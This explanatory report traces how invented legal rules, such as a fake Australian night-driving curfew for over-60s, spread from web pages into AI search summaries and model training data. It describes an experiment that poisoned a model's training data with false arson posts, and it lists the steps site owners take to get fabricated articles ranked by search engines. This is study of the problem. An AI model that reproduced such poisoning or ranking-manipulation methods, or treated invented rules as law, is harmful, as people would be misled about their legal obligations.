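# How Plausible False Claims About Law and Policy Spread from Web Text into Language Models

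## How a statement about the law reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots use language models, as do the AI-written summaries that now appear above many search results. People use both to find out about the law, such as whether they may drive at night, what it costs to register a company, or when they can draw a pension. Some of the answers contain false legal claims, which are statements about what a law, ruling or official policy says or requires that are untrue for the place and date they name. Such a claim was often on a web page before it appeared in an answer.

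In 2025 a website called GK Spatios published an article, under the name James Bair, about an invented night-driving restriction for Australians aged 60 and older. The supposed rule had a start date, 1 October 2025, and a sensible-sounding reason, the higher risk that older drivers face after dark. *Older drivers targeted by fake news websites*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, quotes a Facebook post that shared the link and put the curfew at 10 pm to 5 am. Western Australia's transport department denied the rule on 8 September in Transport WA's *False claims about curfews for drivers over 60 spread online* (2025). Late that year the radio presenter Hamish Macdonald interviewed Catherine King, Australia's Minister for Infrastructure and Transport. He said that when his team searched Google to check whether the "new road rules" were real, the AI-written summary repeated fake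 rules because it was drawing on the fake articles. Macdonald was speaking of several invented rules and did not say which ones the summary repeated. The last step for the curfew is therefore an assumption, in which a driver of 63 asks whether she may drive at night, the search system fetches the GK Spatios article, and the model confidently states the rule and its start date.

### What a model learns from

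Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible next token. During pretraining, which gives the weights most of their values, the developer's software runs through an enormous collection of text called the training corpus. At each point, the software compares the model's estimate with the token that actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This procedure is the same for true and false sentences.

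Most developers describe the later stages only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI published all of them for its Olmo 3 models, which are described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained them on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and on a further 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. In post-training, the last stage, the models imitated example answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and received rewards for answers that passed a check. Post-training turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, but most of the material for its answers, including those about law, comes from the much larger pretraining text.

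That text comes mainly from the open web. Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies the web, supplied 76.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together 0.04%. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and it leaves out pages that require a login.

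Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. A first round of filters cut these to 38.8 billion by removing spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small program then scored each page's quality by how closely it resembled sample texts, many of them chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so the team could drop low-scoring pages and repeat high-scoring ones. None of these steps tests whether the statements on a page are true. A fluent, well-organised article about a driving curfew is likely to pass unless its address is already on the blocklist.

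Legal material is also scattered across the web, so nobody can inspect it in one place. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. One topic is "Crime & Law", but they put taxes, regulations and litigation under finance and business, and the legislative process under politics. A statement about the law can appear in a news article, a personal blog, a comment thread or a page of frequently asked questions. The sample of 200 billion tokens also came from many publishers, with about 18,500 web domains contributing more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million contributing fewer.

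Developers can add official legal text to their training data. Henderson, Krass and colleagues released about 256 gigabytes of it in *Pile of Law* (2022), drawn from 35 sources, including court opinions, statutes, regulations and agency publications. It is mostly unknown which developers have added such text, or how much. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers usually publish a corpus's size, main sources and collection cutoff date, but keep its detailed composition private. Islam and Zaman, in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), checked the documentation of 41 model releases whose weights anyone can download. Only three met their standard for disclosing the subject make-up of the pretraining data, and all three were among the few whose developers also share training code and data. For most models, then, an outsider cannot find out what proportion of the corpus concerns law,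 or whether it contains a particular false page.

### The two routes

A web page can affect an answer through the weights or through the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and anything other software has added. In retrieval, a search system fetches documents in response to a question and adds them to the prompt. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) calls the knowledge encoded in the weights "parametric knowledge" and the knowledge supplied in the prompt "contextual knowledge". A single answer can draw on both. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to rely on their weights for well-known facts and on retrieved text where their internal confidence is low.

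New web text is slow to reach a model's weights. Olmo 3's web text stops at 31 December 2024, training the larger model took about 56 days, and the report on it came out in December 2025. The curfew story circulated in September 2025, months too late for that corpus. Retrieval avoids this delay because a search system can fetch a page as soon as it has indexed it, so an AI summary could repeat invented road rules while the rumour was still going round. Once a page is in the training corpus, it continues to affect the model's answers for as long as people use that model, even if the publisher deletes the page a week after the cutoff.

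Retrieval also lets users see more of where an answer comes from. The system knows which documents it fetched and can show links to them, so a careful reader can discover that a claim about a curfew comes from a site called GK Spatios. But the summaries blend several pages into one text, and researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, write that users are now likely to stop reading at the summary. An answer from the model's weights has no such links. Researchers, unlike ordinary chatbot users, have methods for estimating which training examples or parts of a network contributed to an answer, but Augenstein describes these methods as expensive, dependent on full access to the weights and liable to give contradictory results.

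The largest difference is in how errors are corrected. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026), written from inside the UK's Department for Business and Trade, describes a retrieval error. Someone who asked Google the cost of setting up a charity got an AI overview that gave £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. The main government page had the right figures, but the overview used an unmaintained page, also on GOV.UK, because that page mentioned charities and the main one did not.

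The department could act on this without help from any AI company. Its staff searched for guidance pages that had no owner, had not been updated in five years and had received fewer than 11 views in that time. They immediately found 150 and redirected them. They decided against leaving the pages up with a banner marking them as withdrawn, because people in user research had skipped past such banners. Staff also wrote new pages, each gathering all the rules on one task. Before one of these went up, Microsoft's Copilot told owners that a holiday let must have an energy rating of E or better. Afterwards it answered, more accurately, that this depends on several factors. This is only one comparison, and Copilot itself may have changed in the meantime. Some of the redirects lead to copies in the National Archives. A reader asked below the post whether AI crawlers can reach those copies too, but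 no one has replied.

Courts offer another way to correct retrieved answers. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that a German court issued a preliminary decision barring Google from spreading false claims about two Munich publishers after its AI Overviews wrongly linked them to scams. The publishers had reputations to defend, but a false claim about the law, such as an invented curfew, defames no business, so it is hard to see who would bring a similar case.

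None of these measures changes the model's weights. A developer can remove a false claim from the weights by retraining the model. For Olmo 3's larger model, that would mean repeating a run whose cost its makers put at $2.75 million, and the leading companies' models are much larger. A cheaper alternative is knowledge editing, which alters selected weights directly. Augenstein notes that finding out what to edit is a research task of its own, and that an edit can change facts nobody meant to change or erase ones that are rarely mentioned. Most law is rarely mentioned, so it is exposed to this last risk.

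### What makes a statement of law true

A statement of law must rest on enacted text or a binding court decision that is in force in the jurisdiction and on the date the statement names. A jurisdiction is the territory or court system over which a lawmaker or court has power.

- A statute is a written law that a legislature has passed.
- A regulation is a binding rule that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by statute.
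- A bill is a proposed statute, and it binds nobody until it has been through every step of enactment.
- A precedent is a court decision that later courts follow on the same legal question, and lower courts in the same system generally must.
- The holding is the answer to a legal question that the court had to give in order to decide the case, as opposed to its remarks in passing.
- Overruling is what a court does when it rejects the holding of an earlier case, which then stops being good law.

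Lawyers use the word authority for a statute, regulation or court decision that they cite in support of a statement of law.

The curfew fails the first condition because no parliament or minister in Australia had made the rule. The article also attributed it to the Australian government, although, as King pointed out, the states and territories set rules of that kind, not the federal government. The £13 fee came from the right government's own website but was out of date. The sentence "the Age Pension age in Australia is 67" was true on 21 November 2025, when the benefits agency Services Australia published *Age Pension age is not increasing* (2025) after false reports of a change had spread. Without the country and the date, nobody can tell whether that sentence is right, and a great many sentences about the law on the web give neither.

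Legal documents often lack the information too. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, point out that a case may closely match a question's wording and still be irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it. The meaning of a term in a statute may depend on how an agency has interpreted it over the years, or on the law of another jurisdiction. They therefore treat a ruling's date, jurisdiction and relation to other rulings as critical data that someone has to record alongside the text. Overruling a judgment doesn't change its text, so a model that learns only from that text can't tell that the judgment was overruled.

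### Why summaries stand in for the law

Official legal text would still be the best thing to learn from if it were easy to get. It is typically public record, but Koenecke and colleagues describe several obstacles to turning it into usable files. Documents are spread across jurisdictions and providers. Many are in databases that charge for access and whose operators have no reason to make bulk downloading simple, such as PACER, the record system of the US federal courts. Some courts publish clean digital files, but others publish scans of poor printouts. Software that extracts text from these scans may mix line numbers into the sentences or put a prosecutor's words under another speaker's name.

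Under US law nobody owns the copyright in a judicial opinion, but since *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888) publishers have been able to claim copyright in the explanatory notes they write around one. Notes that a state commissions are also free of copyright, after a 2020 Supreme Court ruling. The part that would help a non-lawyer most is therefore often under copyright. In Canada, getting around such obstacles has taken a lot of work. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) presents an open collection that Sean Rehaag and Simon Wallace offer as an alternative to CanLII, the country's main free legal website. The collection includes 954 federal statutes and labels its text as unofficial.

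Even a person with the right document open may not understand it, since the law takes years of specialised study and most people have no lawyer to ask. Koenecke and colleagues cite a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with over 90% of their substantial civil legal problems. So people read summaries in news reports, law firms' blogs, forum answers and government guidance. These pages are free, need no login and are written in ordinary prose, and the same qualities get a page into Common Crawl and past the filters. Many models, too, were probably trained on summaries of the law more often than on the originals, but outsiders can't measure this because so few developers disclose what their corpora contain.

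Officials usually advise people to check the official source. Services Australia warns that AI search summaries can include false information from fake, outdated and scam websites, and asks people to verify details on its own site. King likewise told listeners to check with state transport departments. This advice works well against an invented curfew, but it would not have helped with the company fee, because the page with the old price was on GOV.UK. Di Tunno has also seen AI systems take figures from government press releases, and warns that a release announcing a change can be mistaken for current policy long after the policy has changed again.

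## Kinds of false legal claim, and whether a model copied or invented them

An outdated government press release and an article about an imaginary curfew can both give a reader a false legal claim, but they need different checks. The press release describes something real, so a checker needs to find out what happened afterward, whereas disproving the curfew means searching the road rules and finding no such rule. False legal claims fall into six kinds, although one sentence can belong to more than one.

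### Six kinds

An invented authority is a cited case, statute or section that does not exist. American lawyers identify a case by its name and by where it was printed. "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762 (10th Cir. 1993)" begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter and was decided by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives examples of bad citations from court records. In Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* with a database number that belongs to another case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A mismatch like this can also be a slip. The paper reports more than ten typing errors in briefs from before 2022, such as volume 216 for volume 276. If the case exists and the lawyer describes it correctly, a wrong volume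 number is not a false legal claim.

A writer can also cite a real authority but invent a quotation from it or a holding for it. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, on the courts' "inherent power to police themselves", but the quotation is not in the decision. *Chambers* does concern the power of courts to punish bad-faith conduct, so a reader might still learn roughly the right law. A reader would not have done so from a brief in a Pennsylvania defamation case, which cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the damaging words. The opinion contains no such rule. Both cases exist, so finding these errors requires reading the opinions rather than just looking up the case names.

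The driving curfew is an invented rule with no citation. Another example is the answer from GPT-J, an early open model, that The Beatles' *Abbey Road* is an illegal album in the United States. A checker has no case or section to look up for such claims.

A claim that reports a proposal as enacted law contains more truth. Suppose a government announces a bill to freeze rents for two years, and a property website reports that rents are now frozen. The report becomes true once the law takes effect. If the bill lapses instead, the website still describes a law that never existed, although the minister and bill number it gives are real.

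A web page that states a repealed or overruled law may have been accurate when it was written. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tests how well models answer questions about Thai law, includes the case of a woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings, but a 2015 version added them. The statement that a sister cannot claim was therefore correct for the 2014 case but is false now.

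Some amendments, though, change only a rule's wording. Thailand's divorce law used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it equally between "each spouse", so an old page about the equal split is still correct. Among 759 test cases that relied on amended law, the amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 and only the wording in 331.

Finally, a writer may state an open question as settled. Federal appeals courts in different parts of the United States can disagree about a point of law until the Supreme Court decides it. Suppose one has held that lenders must send a certain notice on paper, another has held that email is enough, and no other court has ruled. If a blogger tells all American borrowers to expect a paper notice, that advice is right in the first court's region and wrong in the second's, and the question is still open in the rest of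 the country.

### Satire, hypotheticals and corrections

A text makes a false legal claim only if it asserts that claim. A satirical article about passports for cats asserts nothing about the law, and neither does an exam question that begins "suppose a state makes it a crime to own a ladder". Court judgments contain many sentences that the judge does not assert, because judges usually set out the losing side's reading of a statute before rejecting it. Transport WA's denial of the curfew and AAP's fact-check are also accurate, although both repeat the false rule to debunk it.

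These texts still matter because a reader can repeat a sentence without its context. Someone who posts a screenshot of the cat passport rule without the name of the satirical site has made a false legal claim. A model can do much the same. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. They marked the answer false because they accepted only literal truth about the real world. One therefore has to judge the page and the answer separately, because an answer can be a copied falsehood even if the page it came from misled nobody.

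### Copied and invented falsehoods

A copied falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats from text it has processed, while an invented falsehood appears in none of that text. An invented falsehood is commonly called a hallucination, but researchers disagree on what counts as one. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, does not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outputs that conflict with the training corpus from outputs that conflict with the facts of the world, and measures only the second kind. A model that repeated the curfew from its training text would therefore be hallucinating according to *Large Legal Fictions* but not according to *HalluLens*. Most published figures for legal hallucination also do not show where the errors came from.

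Removing false pages from a corpus can prevent only the falsehoods a model copies, not those it invents. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pretraining would produce a model that makes errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true, partly because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and a model that has seen it once may not have learned it. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. The volume and page number of a little-known judgment probably resemble birthdays in this way.

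An invented falsehood can consist entirely of real parts. *Graham v. Richardson* (1971) and *Committee for Public Education v. Nyquist* (1973) are real Supreme Court cases. The invented case "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" looks plausible because it combines a surname from each.

A false legal claim can also be a true statement about one place applied to another. When asked which relative a person may not marry in California, GPT-3 answered a first cousin. California allows such marriages, but about half of US states prohibit them, so the corpus probably contained many true statements about bans in other states. The model may have copied its claim from a text that wrongly applied the ban to California, such as a forum post. If the corpus contained no such text, the model invented the claim by applying other states' law to California. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which happened.

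Lin and colleagues wrote that question to provoke what they call imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. Their 817 questions covered 38 categories, including law. The best model of the time answered 58% of all the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. The researchers chose questions that some people get wrong and discarded many that GPT-3 consistently got right, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

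They also found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. This would be expected if larger models learn popular misconceptions more thoroughly, although the researchers accepted that models may have answered some questions wrongly for other reasons. The trend reversed in several later models whose developers had changed the training or the choice of training text.

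### How to tell them apart

The most direct check is to search the training corpus for the claim, but this is possible only if the developer has published the corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for earlier models in the Allen Institute's Olmo family. It searches 3.2 billion training documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. Users can open the matching documents and, for most web pages, see the original address.

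Searching the corpus works best for invented authorities, since a case name and number have a more or less fixed form. If "Graham v. Nyquist" appears nowhere in the corpus, the model very probably invented it. A rule is harder to search for, because pages could describe the driving curfew in many different ways and a word-for-word search might miss them all. A match can also mislead, because the matching page might be a fact-check. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, and *DataDignity* (2026) gives the same warning about methods that rank documents by how well they support an answer. More elaborate methods of attributing an answer to training examples have not always helped. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), they did worse than an ordinary keyword search.

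Corpus searches outside law have found both falsehoods that models seem to have drawn from their training text and falsehoods they seem to have invented. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that an OLMo model recommended 73 software packages that did not exist, and that 28 of their names were in its training corpus. The researchers read a sample of the matching documents for each model they studied and found that some names belonged to a file in somebody's own project, a discontinued package or a component of another package. In these cases the model had apparently picked up a real name and misapplied it. The researchers also asked models to describe meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped. Many models did so, but the two names seldom appeared together in any training document, which suggests that the models invented the meetings.

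Another check, which needs no access to the corpus, is to ask a model the same question more than once. Answers can vary because software can pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates. A model that is inventing a holding may give a different one each time, but it should repeat a claim that appeared many times in its training text. Dahl and colleagues used a version of this check for questions without an answer key, such as a case's central holding. They asked each question twice and looked for contradictions, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right. They treated the resulting error rate as a minimum because a model can also give the same wrong answer twice.

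A model can repeat a false answer without having copied it. When Dahl and colleagues asked who had written various Supreme Court opinions, Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often. Story was a famous judge, and the model could favour his name without having been trained on any page that credited him with the wrong case. Agreement between samples is therefore only weak evidence of copying, though disagreement is fair evidence of invention. A check on a model's confidence is also likely to miss many copied falsehoods, because the model may repeat them consistently.

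Comparing models with different training data can sometimes show whether a model copied or invented a claim. For example, Olmo 3's web text is older than the curfew article, so if Olmo 3 described the curfew without searching the web, it could not have copied the claim from that article. The comparison is less informative when several companies' models make the same mistake, because their training data overlaps. The best evidence comes from training two models on data that differs only in whether it includes the false claim.

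### Has anyone traced a false law into a model's weights?

Two searches of a large archive of research preprints found no study that traced a particular false law from a web page into a model's weights. Neither search covered law journals or the wider web, so such a study may exist. The closest work they found is *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which reports an experiment on false posts about arson arrests.

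During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported taking legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. They kept the amount and position of the text the same, and ran each version three times with different random settings. They then used 12 prompts, 10 of which did not mention arson, to ask the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

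Models given the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models given neutral text and 3 of 36 for models given the corrected posts. Since only the text differed, most of the 15 false answers must have been copied from the false posts. The effect varied across the three runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12. The story of arson arrests also persisted more than the figure of 183, which some models left out when they described the arrests.

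This shows that a model can learn false claims from public text and repeat them in answers to neutral questions, but not that one article about a curfew would have the same effect. The 100 passages about the fires made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. An article of about 600 tokens would be roughly one ten-billionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

### How often models invent law

The best-known figures are now of historical interest. Dahl and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on American cases drawn at random from federal trial courts, appeals courts and the Supreme Court. They asked, for example, which court had decided a case, who wrote the opinion and whether it upheld the lower court's decision. On direct questions with a checkable answer, error rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. Some of these errors, such as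 a wrong judge's name, are not false statements about what the law requires. The random sample also included many obscure cases, and the models did worst on trial court decisions, which few people write about.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, at Princeton, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of the model behind free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against two legal databases. They counted a citation as failed if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. About 25% failed for the GPT-3.5 versions. The rate dropped to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 had, and chose less famous ones, which gave them more opportunities for error.

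Akarajaradwong and colleagues report very different results for November 2026. They gave 33 models the facts of 500 Thai court cases, asked them to answer with no documents to consult, and checked whether each statute section the models cited existed.

| Model | Cited sections that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
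| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

Size only partly explains the high rates. Most of the downloadable models recalled hardly any Thai law, so they were largely guessing. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

The age of the models explains part of the difference between the two studies. The newest model in the Princeton study was a year old by the time of the Thai results. The Princeton team also tested only OpenAI's models, and its prompts were unusually likely to produce invented citations because the team had worked backwards from court filings that contained AI-invented ones. One prompt is a request for an objection to a judge's refusal to waive court fees, with instructions to cite supporting cases, so the model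 has to find authority for one side even if little exists. The Thai questions are instead about how a court would decide.

The Thai check is also easier to pass. The researchers' compilation of Thai statutes has about 106,000 sections in 5,912 laws, and lawyers cite the main codes constantly. A model that remembers the right code but the wrong section will pass as long as the code has a section with that number. American courts have published millions of opinions, and a citation to one of them passes the Princeton check only if the name and the number match. Because the checks differ, comparing 6.57% with zero doesn't show how much models have improved. Neither study gives a rate for everyday questions from tenants, drivers and pensioners.

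Both studies count citations that fail a lookup, but neither determines whether a model copied a fake case from a court filing or made it up. They also miss most false claims that cite a real authority or cite nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 invented no sections, but its answers from memory scored 7.40 out of 10 on the Thai bar's marking scheme, which also covers the verdict and the reasoning. A reader who looked up every section it cited would have found them all, even in answers that reached the wrong result.

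## Invented rules on news-like websites and social media

The supposed night curfew for Australian drivers aged 60 and over was one of many invented rules that spread in 2025 through websites made to look like news and through social media videos.

### The over-60s curfew

The article on GK Spatios said the government had "announced today adding a new traffic update" and that the law would apply in every state and territory from 1 October 2025. AAP found that the article gave no references and that parts of it made no sense. A search for the text led to more articles by "James Bair" on other sites with the same design and branding. In *Senior drivers targeted in flood of fake online reports*, Atkinson lists other rules from these articles, including $2,200 fines for losing control of a car while sneezing and for driving in slippers.

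The story gained details as it spread. In *Fake news sparks fears of night driving ban for over-60s*, Schmidt (2025) quotes versions that justified the rule by older drivers' slower reactions, tiredness and sensitivity to glare. In *Scam alert*, Page describes another version, in which Western Australia was considering exemptions for people who passed a health test. Page also writes that the claim reached social media groups in Perth and other states within three days, and quotes a Reddit user who was surprised that Google's news aggregator had picked it up.

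No published count shows how many people saw the curfew story, so the complaints are the best sign of its reach. A caller named Linda raged about it on the Sydney radio station 2GB. Catherine King, the federal transport minister, told Hamish Macdonald in their radio interview that people who emailed her mostly told her off rather than asking whether the rule was real. In a letter quoted by OverSixty, someone asked whether the government would pay for taxis.

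Governments quickly denied the claims. Western Australia had posted a denial online by 8 September, and within two days the federal transport department and those of New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland had told AAP that the claims were false. King posted a denial on Facebook, replied to every email and asked other members of parliament to do the same. Her office also contacted the platforms, and some took posts down. But South Australia's motoring association, the RAA, was still warning drivers about the story on 9 October, after a spike in calls from worried members, according to Compass' *RAA warns over fake AI article targeting older drivers with curfew rumours* (2025). By January AAP was debunking a new set of invented rules for Victoria, in Atkinson's *No truth to 'tough' new road rules claim* (2026).

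Nobody has publicly identified who ran the sites. King at first blamed "hostile overseas actors", but said in the later interview that the government did not know who was responsible. The evidence for a commercial motive is better. Page reports that links attached to the articles led to sites selling fake weight-loss treatments, and a cyber investigator told AAP that the text looked AI-generated and designed to draw web traffic.

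### Counting the British versions

The best-known example in Britain is a story headlined "Driving Licence Update: New Rules for Over-62s Starting 22 September 2025". Waugh (2025), in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* in the trade publication Press Gazette, gives an estimate of 41 million views on Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google's software selects for each user of an Android phone or Google app.

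The estimate came from Malcolm Coles, a consultant to publishers, who used two commercial tools that track which stories rank highly in Discover. The tools are imperfect because every user's feed is different, though Coles had never known them to exaggerate. In a second article, *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (2025), Waugh explains that the tools measure how many people can see a story in their phone apps. The 41 million is therefore best read as an estimate of how many people were shown the headline, which would be more than half the country. It doesn't measure how many opened the article or believed it, and it excludes anyone who saw the claim only on Facebook or in a search.

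*Revealed*, published by the fact-checking charity Full Fact in September 2025, describes 10 false or unsupported claims about new limits on personal freedom. Full Fact found 47 posts making these claims, with 313,666 shares between them. By December it had checked at least 45 more claims, including one about a supposed £500 tax on Christmas decorations, and had found at least 163,000 shares of those (*New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*, 2025).

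The drop in shares does not mean that people lost interest, because both totals come from partial samples and platforms kept deleting the accounts that Full Fact was trying to count. The 45 claims are only those its staff chose to check. A third figure, 8.4 million views, covers dozens of misleading videos from just four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts. Some of the videos predate the September investigation, and a person who watched three of them may count as three views.

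One of the British claims closely resembled the Australian curfew. Full Fact's *Fake nighttime pensioner driving ban rumour spreads online* describes videos about a supposed ban on pensioners driving between 10 pm and 6 am, starting on 10 October. The videos played a voice like the prime minister's over old footage of him speaking about other subjects. People shared them over 2,000 times, and the Department for Transport denied the claim.

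### What an invented rule earns

Site owners make money from advertising, so they need visitors rather than accuracy. The Independent's *Benefits misinformation spreads online as millions grapple with cost of living* describes pages about imaginary benefit payments that showed visitors hundreds of advertisements. Waugh estimates that the fake Discover stories earned their publishers tens of thousands in revenue. Google also earns money from Discover, since about one in six items in the feed is an advertisement.

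Invented policy news on TikTok probably has to be cheap to make if it is to earn a profit. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government*, found 73 accounts that had posted 6,042 videos since May, many announcing policies that did not exist. In one week of December, 28 accounts that met TikTok's published thresholds for payment posted 161 videos and drew 606,000 views. At the $4 to $8 per thousand views that creators report earning, those videos would have earned $2,424 to $4,848, or about $15 to $30 each. TikTok does not disclose whom it pays, so the accounts may have earned nothing. Even $30 would hardly pay a person to research and film a news item, but software can produce a script and a voice for almost nothing.

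The owners also need people to find their pages. Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who has catalogued more than 8,300 AI-generated sites in French, described the usual method to Waugh:

1. The owner buys an expired web address that Google used to list in its news services.
2. The owner installs a page design that loads quickly on phones.
3. Software generates several articles on whatever is popular on social networks, with large pictures and alarming headlines.
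4. The owner posts the links in Facebook groups or buys fake clicks, so that Google's software treats the articles as popular.

The Australian technology site Pickr found at least 70 websites carrying similar false stories, about 56 of them on Australian addresses. Its *Australian sites part of a misinformation effort breaking search* reports that previous owners of the addresses included a removal firm in liquidation, a closed restaurant and a former senator. Google's software appears to treat an address as more reliable if it has been in use for years. Australian rules require a business number to register an Australian address, but some of the new registrations were in names such as "Example Pty Ltd".

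Invented rules also face little competition in search results. Before September 2025, no transport department had reason to publish a page saying that people over 60 may drive at night, so anyone searching for the curfew would probably have found mainly pages that asserted it. This is a data void, a question on which so few documents exist that one page can decide the answer. Dobie, in *Fake AI-generated Australian road rules taking over Google*, writes that site owners try to supply that page by matching the exact words people search for and being the first to "break" the news. They build another site when Google drops one.

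Google gave Pickr a similar explanation, saying that for some searches there may be little high-quality information to show. That cannot explain every case. When Pickr searched for a supposed Queensland fine for holding a coffee cup, Google ranked a false page above the state government's own page.

### Dates, penalties and an official tone

Most of these stories give a start date and a penalty, and many name an agency. One of the British videos claimed that "enhanced customs monitoring" would begin on 4 August, and that a person's fourth trip abroad in a year would trigger an alert to the "mobility oversight unit". This unit, supposedly under the tax authority and the Home Office, would compare the traveller's income with their lifestyle. Neither the system nor the unit exists. Coles thinks such stories work because the information is "so detailed that it feels like it must be reliable".

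Some of the details are real facts used in the wrong context. The $2,200 fine for sneezing matches the maximum fine for negligent driving in New South Wales, which Wise (2025) gives in *No, eating and drinking while driving hasn't been recently outlawed*. British drivers must renew their licences every three years from the age of 70, and newspapers had recently reported a government plan for compulsory eye tests, so a ban on pensioners driving at night could sound like the next step.

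The evidence that these features persuade people is weak, because it comes from stories that succeeded. None of these investigations compared them with stories that failed, or tested the same rule with and without a date. King suggested that the curfew story also succeeded because friends had passed it on and many people already distrusted the government. Details can also expose a story as false. An Australian who knows that the states make road rules has good reason to doubt a road rule that the federal government has supposedly imposed nationwide.

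The pattern is much older than AI. Samuel Peters, an Anglican clergyman who stayed loyal to Britain, was driven from his Connecticut estate at the start of the American Revolution and moved to London. In his 1781 *General History of Connecticut*, he listed more than 40 laws that he attributed to the Puritan colony of New Haven. He wrote them in the style of a legal code, with penalties. No woman was to kiss her child on the Sabbath, anyone who brought in cards or dice would pay £5, and every man had to have his hair "cut round according to a cap". He called them the "Blue Laws" and said they "were never suffered to be printed".

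New Haven did have strict laws, but it had printed them. As Mahoney (2022) explains in *The Long, Ambiguous History of Connecticut’s Blue Laws*, the colony revised its code in 1655 and received 500 copies from a London printer. These later became rare, so few of Peters's readers could compare his list with the original. Historians disagree about whether he meant to discredit the Puritans or to write a tall tale, and readers at the time could not tell whether he was joking.

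Connecticut's secretary of state reprinted the real code in 1838, and the historian James Hammond Trumbull published a full refutation of Peters in 1876. But the next year Samuel Jarvis McCormick, a descendant of Peters, reissued the book with a preface defending it. He argued that Trumbull's search through the printed laws proved little, because Peters had said that the Blue Laws were never printed. He also quoted a professor who had declared in 1872 that the laws were "confirmed without a doubt". Peters had to write and print a book to spread his invented laws, while the owner of a fake news site can publish several in an afternoon.

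### From fake pages to chatbots

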